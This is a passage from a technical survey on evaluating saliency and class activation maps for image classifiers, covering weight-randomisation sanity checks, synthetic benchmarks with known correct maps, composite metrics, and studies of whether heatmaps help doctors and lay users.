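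Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct these faults. They first compared randomising the layers from the top down, the usual order, with randomising them from the bottom up, on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy fell to chance once the first layer was randomised. Bottom-up randomisation changed the maps more, including those from guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, but the ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

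Their Smooth version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the effect of noise in any single map. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did worse on this version, as one would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument. The gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

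Their Efficient version replaces the comparison of two maps with a measure of complexity. The program sorts a map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. If `H` is the entropy for the trained network and `H'` the entropy for a fully random one, the score is

`(H' − H) / H`

The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be more disordered. This version needs only two maps per image and doesn't depend on the order of the layers. But the entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, so shuffling a map's pixels wouldn't change its score.

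Random values scored lower on the Efficient version than on the original test, as they should, but they didn't always come last. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked slightly below them in some settings. No method was consistently best. Hedström and colleagues found that every method's explanations changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so all the methods they tested pass if the test is treated as yes-or-no.

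### Which conclusions from 2018 still hold

Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all still accept the basic principle that a map should depend on the weights of the network it explains. The warning about judging maps by eye also still holds, because none of the later work gives a way to tell from one convincing map whether the network was trained.

Grad-CAM's pass has held up in newer experiments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised all the convolutional and linear layers of two networks and compared the maps of 565 ImageNet images before and after:

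| Method | VGG-16, rank correlation | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank correlation | ResNet-50, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 |
| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.266 | 0.145 |

All three methods pass, but the table can't be used to rank them. Grad-CAM++ has the lowest rank correlation on ResNet-50, −0.502, which means its map for the random network tended to be high where the original was low. That is a large change, but it doesn't show whether the original map was right. The ResNet-50 also kept its trained batch normalisation, so it wasn't completely random.

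The 2018 claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model was too strong. Its maps change on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, and also when the lower layers are randomised first. But its maps of ordinary images can look the same for a trained network and a random one, which is still a reason not to use it to look for faults.

The test also helps interpret other scores. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, randomised its network from the top down and used rank correlation to compare the maps of 40 apple images before and after. With only the classifier random, the correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. With the whole network random, it was 0.18 and 0.26. SmoothGrad's peaks fell on the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's, but the paper warns against taking that at face value, because much of the SmoothGrad map came from the structure of the image rather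 than from what the classifier had learned.

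## Building cases where the right map is known

A wrong map can pass the weight test, as the flipped Grad-CAM map did. An evaluator needs a correct map known in advance, called a ground-truth attribution, to catch the error. Ordinary networks and photographs don't come with one, so researchers build cases that do. Some constrain the network so that its structure determines which parts of the image can affect the output. Others construct the data so that only certain pixels carry information about the label, which means an accurate network must use them.

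### When the last layer gives the answer

The simplest constrained network ends in a single weighted sum. Suppose its last convolutional layer has one activation map with two cells, and the final layer has a separate weight for each cell:

```
activations                       [  2   1 ]
weights                           [ −1   5 ]
contributions to the logit        [ −2   5 ]    logit = −2 + 5 = 3

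HiResCAM                          [ −2   5 ]
Grad-CAM, average gradient 2      [  4   2 ]
```

The gradient of the logit with respect to each activation is its weight, so HiResCAM's products equal the contributions to the logit. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, for both cells. Its map peaks in the left cell, which lowered the logit. After ReLU and rescaling, the HiResCAM heatmap is [0, 1] and the Grad-CAM heatmap is [1, 0.5].

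The same calculation works for any number of cells and activation maps. If `A_k(i)` is the activation of map `k` in cell `i`, `w_k(i)` its weight and `b` a constant, then

```
logit       = b + Σ_i Σ_k w_k(i) · A_k(i)
HiResCAM(i) = Σ_k w_k(i) · A_k(i)
Grad-CAM(i) = Σ_k average(w_k) · A_k(i)
```

HiResCAM's cells always add up to the logit minus `b`. Grad-CAM is guaranteed to give the same result only if each feature map's weight is the same in every cell, which global average pooling ensures.

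The guarantee that Draelos and Carin proved for HiResCAM depends on this single weighted sum, so it doesn't cover earlier layers or networks such as VGG-16 that end in several fully connected layers. Standard ResNets and DenseNets qualify, but they also use pooling, so Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling to make the two methods differ.

For these two networks, the true map is known even for ordinary photographs. On Pascal VOC, the average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true one ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the ResNet, and from 0.70 to 2.80 on the DenseNet. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, but only because its formula defines the true map here. Because Grad-CAM's error varies so much between classes, a few examples could make it look small or large.

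### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose output cannot depend on the bottom of the picture. They removed the last max-pooling step from a VGG-16, which left a 14-by-14 grid. They then fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows of this grid to the next layer.

The five remaining rows still depend on a large area of the image, because each cell responds to pixels well beyond its own square. Tracing these connections back shows that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, can't affect the output. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blocked weights, so it is still a fairly realistic classifier.

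The researchers made 100 composite pictures, each with the top of one photograph above the bottom of another photograph of the same kind of animal. They also generated 100 pictures of one animal stacked on another of its kind. In both sets, the lower animal lies mainly in the strip that the network can't use.

They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map scores 0 and a uniform map about 49, since √(54/224) is 0.49.

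| Method | Composite photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM gives each activation map one weight for the whole grid. If a filter responds to fur, and the upper animal's fur raises the logit, the filter gets a positive weight and the lower animal's fur is highlighted too. Upsampling can't be the main cause of this, because HiResCAM's maps were upsampled the same way and stayed blank over the lower animal.

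The square root makes the numbers look worse than they are. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the sum of squares, compared with 24% for a uniform map, so the strip was mostly faint, though it should have been empty.

HiResCAM makes the opposite mistake. Its gradient is zero in all nine blocked rows, so its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. More than half of that area can still affect the output, because the receptive fields of the cells above extend into it. The score doesn't penalise this omission, and a map with one bright pixel at the top would also score a perfect 0.

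Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about a much smaller, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with `V` filters, max pooling and a single linear layer whose weights for the lower half are zero. All the other weights are random, with standard deviation `τ`. If `V` is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell is at least

`(V − 20)/√V · √(h'w'/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖`

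Here `h` and `w` are the height and width of the activation maps, `h'` and `w'` are their height and width after pooling, and `‖m‖` measures the brightness of the image patch under the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't black, including in the lower half.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average comes after ReLU. The random weights are centred on zero, so the value before ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and each cell should be blank about half the time. The experiment with the trained network is better evidence.

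### Grids of photographs

The grid pointing game also controls what an output depends on, by arranging four photographs from different classes in a two by two grid. The score is the share of a map's positive values that fall on the photograph of the class being explained. A uniform map scores 0.25.

But the network still processes the whole grid. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one can raise the logit of the other, and a map that highlights both may be correct. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removed this ambiguity with a test called DiFull. The test runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own output, so the output for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three.

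The next test puts two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, top left and bottom right. For the top left output, a correct map leaves the bottom right corner empty. A map that highlights only the two photographs, and both equally, scores 0.5.

On VGG11 and ResNet18, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all highlighted both copies at the last layer. LayerCAM did not, because it weights each cell separately. The network with the blocked strip showed the same pattern for the same reason.

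DiFull is an easy test for methods based on pixel gradients, which did almost perfectly because a disconnected photograph has a gradient of zero. In the connected grid, the same methods, when applied at the input, spread their positive values almost evenly over right and wrong photographs. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, DiFull can be used to detect impossible attributions but not to assess the values inside the right photograph.

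They also compared methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the steps after the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients usually has to explain the entire network. When both were applied at the last layer, the two methods located the right photograph in the connected grid about equally well. Comparing each method at its usual layer would have made Grad-CAM look better because its task was easier.

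### A patch with no effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, kept the network unchanged and constructed images for it. They placed two patches on a background of random noise and optimised the patches' pixels. One patch raised the output for a chosen class. The other raised the output for a different class but had almost no effect on the chosen class's output, whether or not the first patch was present.

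The score divides the map's total on the inert patch by its total on the active one, so lower is better. Across 1,000 pictures, Grad-CAM scored 0.135 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.452. At the three earlier stages of a ResNet, Grad-CAM++ scored between 0.815 and 0.906, so it highlighted the inert patch almost as much as the active one.

Grad-CAM does well on this test, although it highlighted the unused animals in the other two. This is probably partly because the inert patch belongs to another class, so the filters that matter for the first class respond to it only weakly, whereas the unused animals had the same class as the animals the model used. The main results also appear to come from a ResNet, on which Grad-CAM is exact at the last layer.

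Removing patches that should have made no difference still changed the output by about 7% on average. The pictures are also nothing like photographs, though Khakzar and colleagues argue that an attribution method should work for any input.

### Relabelling images so that only one clue works

Constructing the data takes more care, because the network may not use the clue that researchers plant. If they stamp a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, a network trained on the X-rays could learn the watermark, the tumours or both, so the right map remains unknown.

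In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) assigned new labels to images at random, then altered only the images with a positive new label, for example by adding a watermark. Only the alteration predicts the new label, so a network that gets nearly all the test images right must be using it.

An earlier dataset shows why random labels matter. It put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly and treated the background as the right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on it could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. Cutting the animals out doesn't solve the problem, because the hole has the same outline as the animal.

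They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of alteration: a watermark, a blurred edge, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of noise. Seventy of the networks classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. A network that guessed would have practically no chance of doing that on 200 test images.

The score is the share of the map's energy that falls in the region where the alteration can appear. Images without the alteration are scored on the same region, because the alteration's absence is also evidence. A correct map should score close to 100%, even if the network uses only part of the region.

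None of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, consistently came close. The best was SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution compared with a set of reference images. It averaged 69%, while a uniform map would have scored 40% because the regions covered 40% of the image on average.

Grad-CAM fell short even though it reproduces the last layer's sum exactly on a ResNet-34. A cell in that layer can respond to a watermark well outside its own square of the image, so a map that is exact for the cells can still be poor at showing which pixels mattered.

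The methods often detected a watermark better than the lack of one. Perhaps the network gives the negative answer unless it finds a watermark. An unmarked image would then contain no positive evidence to highlight, and rescaling would stretch any small remaining values into a normal-looking heatmap.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability `r`, so the birds themselves became partly informative. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, gives the altered region at least 1.5 − `r` of the credit if the classifier is perfect, or at least 70% at `r` = 0.8. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, but its scores followed the expected decline as `r` increased for watermarks and not for the other alterations.

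### Birds with removable parts

The tests so far mostly establish where a map should be blank. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) also estimates how important each highlighted part should be. It uses 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The computer can render the same bird again without its beak, which removes the part without leaving a grey patch or blurred hole.

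The researchers removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images so that the network would be familiar with incomplete birds. They counted as correct every species that has all the remaining parts. They also removed background objects one at a time from the test images. On VGG16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, at least 99% of these removals lowered the logit by less than 5%.

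A map's overall score is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Completeness checks whether the parts that the map marks as important are enough for the network's answer, and whether removing them changes it. It also penalises maps that highlight unimportant parts.
- Correctness compares the map's total on each part with the fall in the logit when that part is missing. It rescales their rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation.
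- Contrastivity uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird. The map for each species should favour the parts that it shares.

These are the average scores for three of the methods:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Among these three, Grad-CAM ranked first on VGG16, second on ResNet-50 and last on the transformer, where its contrastivity was 0.48, about what guessing would give.

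Grad-CAM also did better on VGG16, where it has no guarantee, than on ResNet-50, where it is exact at the last layer. Grid size may explain this. VGG16's last convolutional layer has twice as many cells in each direction as ResNet-50's, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps tend to miss small parts like those of the birds.

Correctness was a weakness of every method. Grad-CAM's score of 0.75 on VGG16 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.5, and its 0.55 on ResNet-50 to 0.1. Part of the problem may lie in the reference values. Hesse and colleagues assume that a simplified model handles each part separately, but they say the real network may not. A species with two parts that are each enough to identify it raises the same problem as the picture with two swans.

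### Six shapes and a new composite score

Researchers can also test the metrics against ground-truth attributions. In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues did so by placing filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the shapes' colour, angle, size and position at random and used the same set of backgrounds for all six classes. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so the researchers took the shape's pixels as the true map.

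They made maps with ten attribution methods, five of them from the CAM family, and measured each map's cosine similarity to the true one. Then they checked how well each metric's scores tracked this similarity, and repeated the check with the FunnyBirds score on the synthetic birds.

Average Drop tracked the reference scores worst on both datasets. ARCC, the researchers' own composite, tracked them best on the shapes dataset. On FunnyBirds, the difference between ARCC and ROAD was not statistically significant.

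ARCC is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

`ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)`

ROAD is the network's confidence after removing the least important pixels minus its confidence after removing the most important ones, averaged over removals of 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels.

This change lowers the score of HalfCAM, the nearly uniform map that got a misleadingly high ADCC. Its tied values make both removal orders arbitrary, so its ROAD should be close to zero. With a ROAD of 0.02, a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5, its ARCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 50) = 0.06, while its ADCC could be 0.73. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ARCC and ROAD both gave low scores to HalfCAM, Fake-CAM and random values.

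ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, but ARCC also depends on the map's values. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which brightens the map without changing the ranking. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

The formula needs an extra rule for bad maps. ROAD is negative if the pixels a map marks as unimportant matter more than those it marks as important. With a ROAD of −0.5 and the other values as before, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 − 2) = 3, although the maximum should be 1. Setting ARCC to zero whenever ROAD is negative would avoid this.

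ARCC's lead on the shapes may not extend to other data. Many of the shapes are small, so a good map is small too, and the complexity term gives small maps better scores. The researchers also took their class activation maps from the shallowest stage of each network, where maps are sharper but noisier than at the usual last layer. A metric that detects scattered noise well has an advantage there.

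The paper then uses ARCC to evaluate its own method, RefineCAM, which multiplies a shallow map by the maps from deeper layers. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to darken a map, which lowers its complexity, so ARCC may favour RefineCAM. RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s score on ConvNeXt-Tiny from 0.47 to 0.65 but lowered it on Swin-Tiny from 0.15 to 0.07.

### What 99% accuracy proves

The backgrounds carry no information about the class, so a network that is right 99% of the time must be using the shapes, but it may not need every pixel of them. One corner of a filled square shows both a right angle and a solid interior, which is enough to rule out the other five classes.

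Cosine similarity penalises a map that shows only part of the true region, even if the network used only that part. If a map evenly highlights a fraction `q` of the region and nothing else, its similarity is √`q`. A map of a quarter of the region therefore scores 0.5, while a map of the whole region scores 1.

The energy share, which Zhou and colleagues use in their test, would be a safer measure. It gives both maps 100%, which is fair because the data show where the evidence is but not how much of it the network needed.

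The edge of the true region is uncertain. An outline is visible only by contrast with the pixels just outside it, so those pixels matter too. For example, the inside of an empty circle is background, but it also distinguishes the circle from a filled one.

Domeniconi and colleagues say that any attribution to the background is definitely an error. High accuracy doesn't quite establish this, because it measures only whether the final answer is right. A round face in a background crowd could slightly raise the logit for "circle" without changing the predicted class, and a faithful map of that logit would highlight the face. Putting the same shape on several backgrounds and recording the logit would show how often this happens. FunnyBirds includes a similar check, and its networks mostly passed.

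*XAI-Units (2025)* points out that reference maps derived from synthetic data may not match the imperfect networks trained on that data. It therefore pairs the data with handcrafted networks whose workings are known. This makes the reference more certain, but the networks tested are less like the ones people use.

### Do the rankings carry over to photographs?

The best available comparison is between FunnyBirds and IDSDS, which the same researchers later developed for ImageNet photographs. Both remove one part of an image at a time and train the network on images with parts removed. Some results were the same in both tests. BagNet scored high, and VGG16 generally scored higher than ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM scored higher than RISE, though on the photographs Integrated Gradients came first with only one of its two baselines.

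Other results differ between the two tests. In IDSDS, the ImageNet test, scores were lower on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50, but in FunnyBirds, the synthetic bird test, RISE and Integrated Gradients both scored higher on the transformer. Grad-CAM and RISE are practically tied on ResNet-50, at 0.55 and 0.56, in the correctness part of FunnyBirds, which is the part most like IDSDS. The two tests are unusually similar, so other pairs of toy and natural tests may well agree less.

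Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds, with textured parts and photographs as backgrounds, and report that this barely changed their results. They think the networks learned to ignore the additions. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the species still differed only in the same five parts, whereas a class of real photographs can have many overlapping clues.

Toy clues may also be too easy to find. *Feature salience (2026)* warns that structures that stand out visually, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, can inflate an attribution method's score. A method that highlights anything conspicuous would then look faithful.

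Zhou and colleagues' experiments are a partial check because they varied how visible each alteration was. Only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently with visibility, so Grad-CAM's scores didn't simply follow the strength of the clue. But real shortcuts are often subtle, and none of the methods was reliable on the less visible alterations.

A failure found on toy pictures carries over to photographs more easily than a ranking of methods does. Grad-CAM averages the gradient the same way on both, so it can highlight regions the network didn't use in either whenever the gradient varies from cell to cell. How often this happens, and whether another method does better, depends on the network and the images.

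An evaluator can make the test case more like the real one by planting a clue in the photographs that the real network will handle. Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run of this kind, in which the evaluator trains a network that is certain to rely on a known feature and then checks whether the chosen method highlights it. The result applies much more directly to the planned evaluation if the trial uses the same architecture, layer and kind of image.

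## Testing whether maps help people

A map can correctly show what a network relied on and still be no use to the person looking at it. Finding out whether it helps means testing people, and researchers do this in three main ways:

| What participants do | What the result measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate maps or choose between them | Whether people like or trust the maps | Habit, colours, how neatly the map covers the object |
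| Predict the network's output | Whether the maps taught them how the network behaves | How easy the output is to guess without a map |
| Decide whether the network is right, or fit to use | Whether the maps expose errors or shortcuts | The person's own knowledge, the network's accuracy |

How much a map helps depends on who reads it and how it is displayed. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which 16 medical professionals used class activation maps to look for spinal fractures and were more accurate when the maps used traditional colours. Another system of this kind helped experienced users most, while less experienced users found it more demanding.

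### Heatmaps in front of doctors

In a 2026 survey, doctors rated heatmaps below no explanation at all on most questions. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians, some of them still students, to rate several ways of explaining a diagnosis from a chest X-ray. These are average ratings from 1 to 5:

| | No explanation | Heatmap | Box around the finding |
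|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 |
| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 |

Heatmaps also led to more false diagnoses than any other option. This result is weaker evidence than the ratings because participants judged only one right and one wrong diagnosis per option, and the heatmap cases may have been harder.

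Ratings can't show whether an explanation improves decisions. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that saliency maps were too broad. Five of them fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned that way. Their distrust was useful if the model was often wrong.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* measured performance instead. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But some of the improvement could have come from seeing each scan a second time, or from learning through the heatmap that the network had found something suspicious.

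*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* makes a better comparison, between predictions alone and predictions with explanations. The 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy cases) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

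*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. It found that attribution maps were more often linked to better impressions of the system, while their effect on decisions was less clear.

### A persuasive map

A study of whether maps help people needs two controls. Some participants should see the same prediction and confidence without a map, to separate the map's effect from the effect of seeing the network's output. Others should see a control map, because any heatmap might make people look longer or direct their attention to the object.

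Even with these controls, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose participants accept or reject a network's predictions, and a persuasive map makes them 20 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong:

| | No map | Persuasive map |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions, if the network is right half the time | 65% | 65% |
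| Correct decisions, if the network is right 90% of the time | 69% | 85% |

When half the predictions are right, the two effects cancel out and participants' accuracy stays at 65%. When 90% are right, the same map seems to help a great deal, even though participants catch only 40% of the errors with the map, compared with 60% without it. Accepting every prediction would score 90%. A study should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions separately.

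Real participants accept many wrong predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a Grad-CAM map for a bird classifier's prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If there were equal numbers of each, they would be correct 52.6% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

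Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They didn't include a group without maps because they had hidden the class names, so people in that group would have had no basis for their answers. The study therefore shows that the maps didn't help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but not that the maps caused the high rate of belief.

Participants still valued the explanations. Across all the methods tested, they would choose a network without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

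### Catching the network's errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included both controls in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 lay participants whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing more, and each other group also saw either a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a control map, or three similar training images from the predicted class. The control map came from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

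The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Two thirds of the images in the pool had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
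| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference on ImageNet, and the small differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not significant.

The researchers also estimated accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, with right and wrong labels in their usual proportions. A simple rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold was correct 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the label and confidence were correct 84.8% of the time. Heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But people shown the control map also beat the simple rule by at least about six points, so much of the benefit didn't depend on showing what the classifier had used.

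People's knowledge of the subject also matters. On unaltered dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the simple rule, probably because most of them couldn't tell similar breeds apart. A study of ImageNet alone would have suggested that adding a person generally improves the result.

### Predicting what the network will do

Maps can help people identify a network's answer without helping them tell when it is wrong. In another of Kim and colleagues' bird studies, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same image, each for a different class. When the network was wrong, they identified its answer 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

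Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested prediction more directly, with 1,150 participants in total. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the network's outputs for seven new images without maps, and repeated both steps twice with new examples. Hiding the maps during the test prevents a map that gives away the answer from looking like a perfect explanation.

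The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group that had trained without maps, so a score of 1 means the maps gave no benefit. The control map again highlighted conspicuous regions without using the network.

| Map during training | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
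| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf and husky network was biased towards using the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM helped people a lot with this network. In the first round, their accuracy was 77.6% with Grad-CAM and 55.7% without maps. On the leaves, SmoothGrad's benefit was statistically significant, but Grad-CAM's wasn't. On the foxes, none of the six methods tested helped.

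### Where the network looked and what it saw

Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps could have been faithful and still not helped participants, because a map shows which part of an image the network used but not which features it used there. If a correct map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a participant still doesn't know whether the network used their size, shape or colour. With the wolves and huskies, knowing that the network used the background was nearly enough, because participants could see that the background was snow.

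To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in what participants already knew. A better test would keep the images and network fixed and add a description of what the network had detected.

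The similar training images in Nguyen and colleagues' study supply some of this missing information by showing what the predicted class looks like. They helped people on ImageNet, but people did better without them on the full set of dog images. The researchers note that the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one.

Automatic scores were poor predictors of which maps would help people. Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relation between deletion scores and benefit to participants. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the highest correlation between a localisation score and people's accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The correlations for the dogs and for Extremal Perturbation were between −0.12 and 0.07. The study calculated these correlations only for images that the network had classified correctly, so they don't show whether localisation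 scores predict how well people catch the network's errors.

These results don't show that deletion is a bad test of faithfulness, because a map's faithfulness doesn't determine whether it is useful. On ImageNet, the control map was useful even though it wasn't faithful.

### Finding a planted flaw

Maps might still help a developer discover that a network relies on a shortcut. Researchers can test this on networks where they have planted a shortcut, much as they do to establish the correct map in advance.

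In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. To confirm that the network had learned this shortcut, they added the same feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and required more than 85% of those images to switch to the class with the planted feature.

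They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that there might be a shortcut. The table gives median ratings. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as the tag, affects the output.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
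|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered people's ratings of the flawed network, but only to the middle of the scale. The only group to reject the network had both TCAV and a warning. The study didn't test class activation maps, which might do better because they are much less noisy than SmoothGrad's maps.

Maps can also highlight features the network doesn't use. In a separate experiment without participants, all four pixel-gradient methods highlighted the tag to some extent even when the network didn't rely on it. The researchers measured this with SSIM, but shared blank areas also raise SSIM scores, so the problem may be smaller than it appears from the scores.

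*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The wolf and husky result also suggests this, at least when the shortcut is easy to see and common in the images.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. For example, adding a smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" for 95.8% of images. They applied 16 attribution methods to images containing such patches and correlated each map with the patch's position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

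No one had to interpret these maps, so this tested the methods rather than people. The test may be too strict, because a correct map might cover only part of the patch. It was also lenient, because every image contained the trigger, and a developer who has no picture with a smiley face can't find this trojan with any heatmap. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate possible triggers, and measured how well these helped people identify the real ones.

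### Matching the test to the question

People look at maps for different reasons. Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that an explanation method can't be declared valid independently of the task. She adds that even a perfect metric wouldn't be enough if users draw their conclusions by looking at the map.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose choosing both the map and its test according to the user's question. If the user asks "Why a sports car?", the map should show all the evidence for that class, including the wheels. If the user asks "Why a sports car and not a convertible?", it should show only what separates the two, so the wheels are probably irrelevant. Users may also ask about a group of classes, as in "Why a car?" or "Why a car and not a truck?"

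Ordinary deletion tests only the evidence for one class. For a comparison of two classes, the researchers make a map of what favours the rival class B over the predicted class A. They black out its top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and compute

`contrastive score = area under the curve of (confidence in A − confidence in B)`

If the map is right, removing the evidence for "convertible" should widen the lead of "sports car", so a higher score is better. The score also includes the original lead, so it is unsuitable for comparing networks that differ in confidence.

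The choice of question can change which method scores better. On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Score-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM on ordinary deletion (14.59 against 14.73, where lower is better). On the contrastive score, a version of Grad-CAM adapted to compare two classes did slightly better (22.64 against 22.10, where higher is better).

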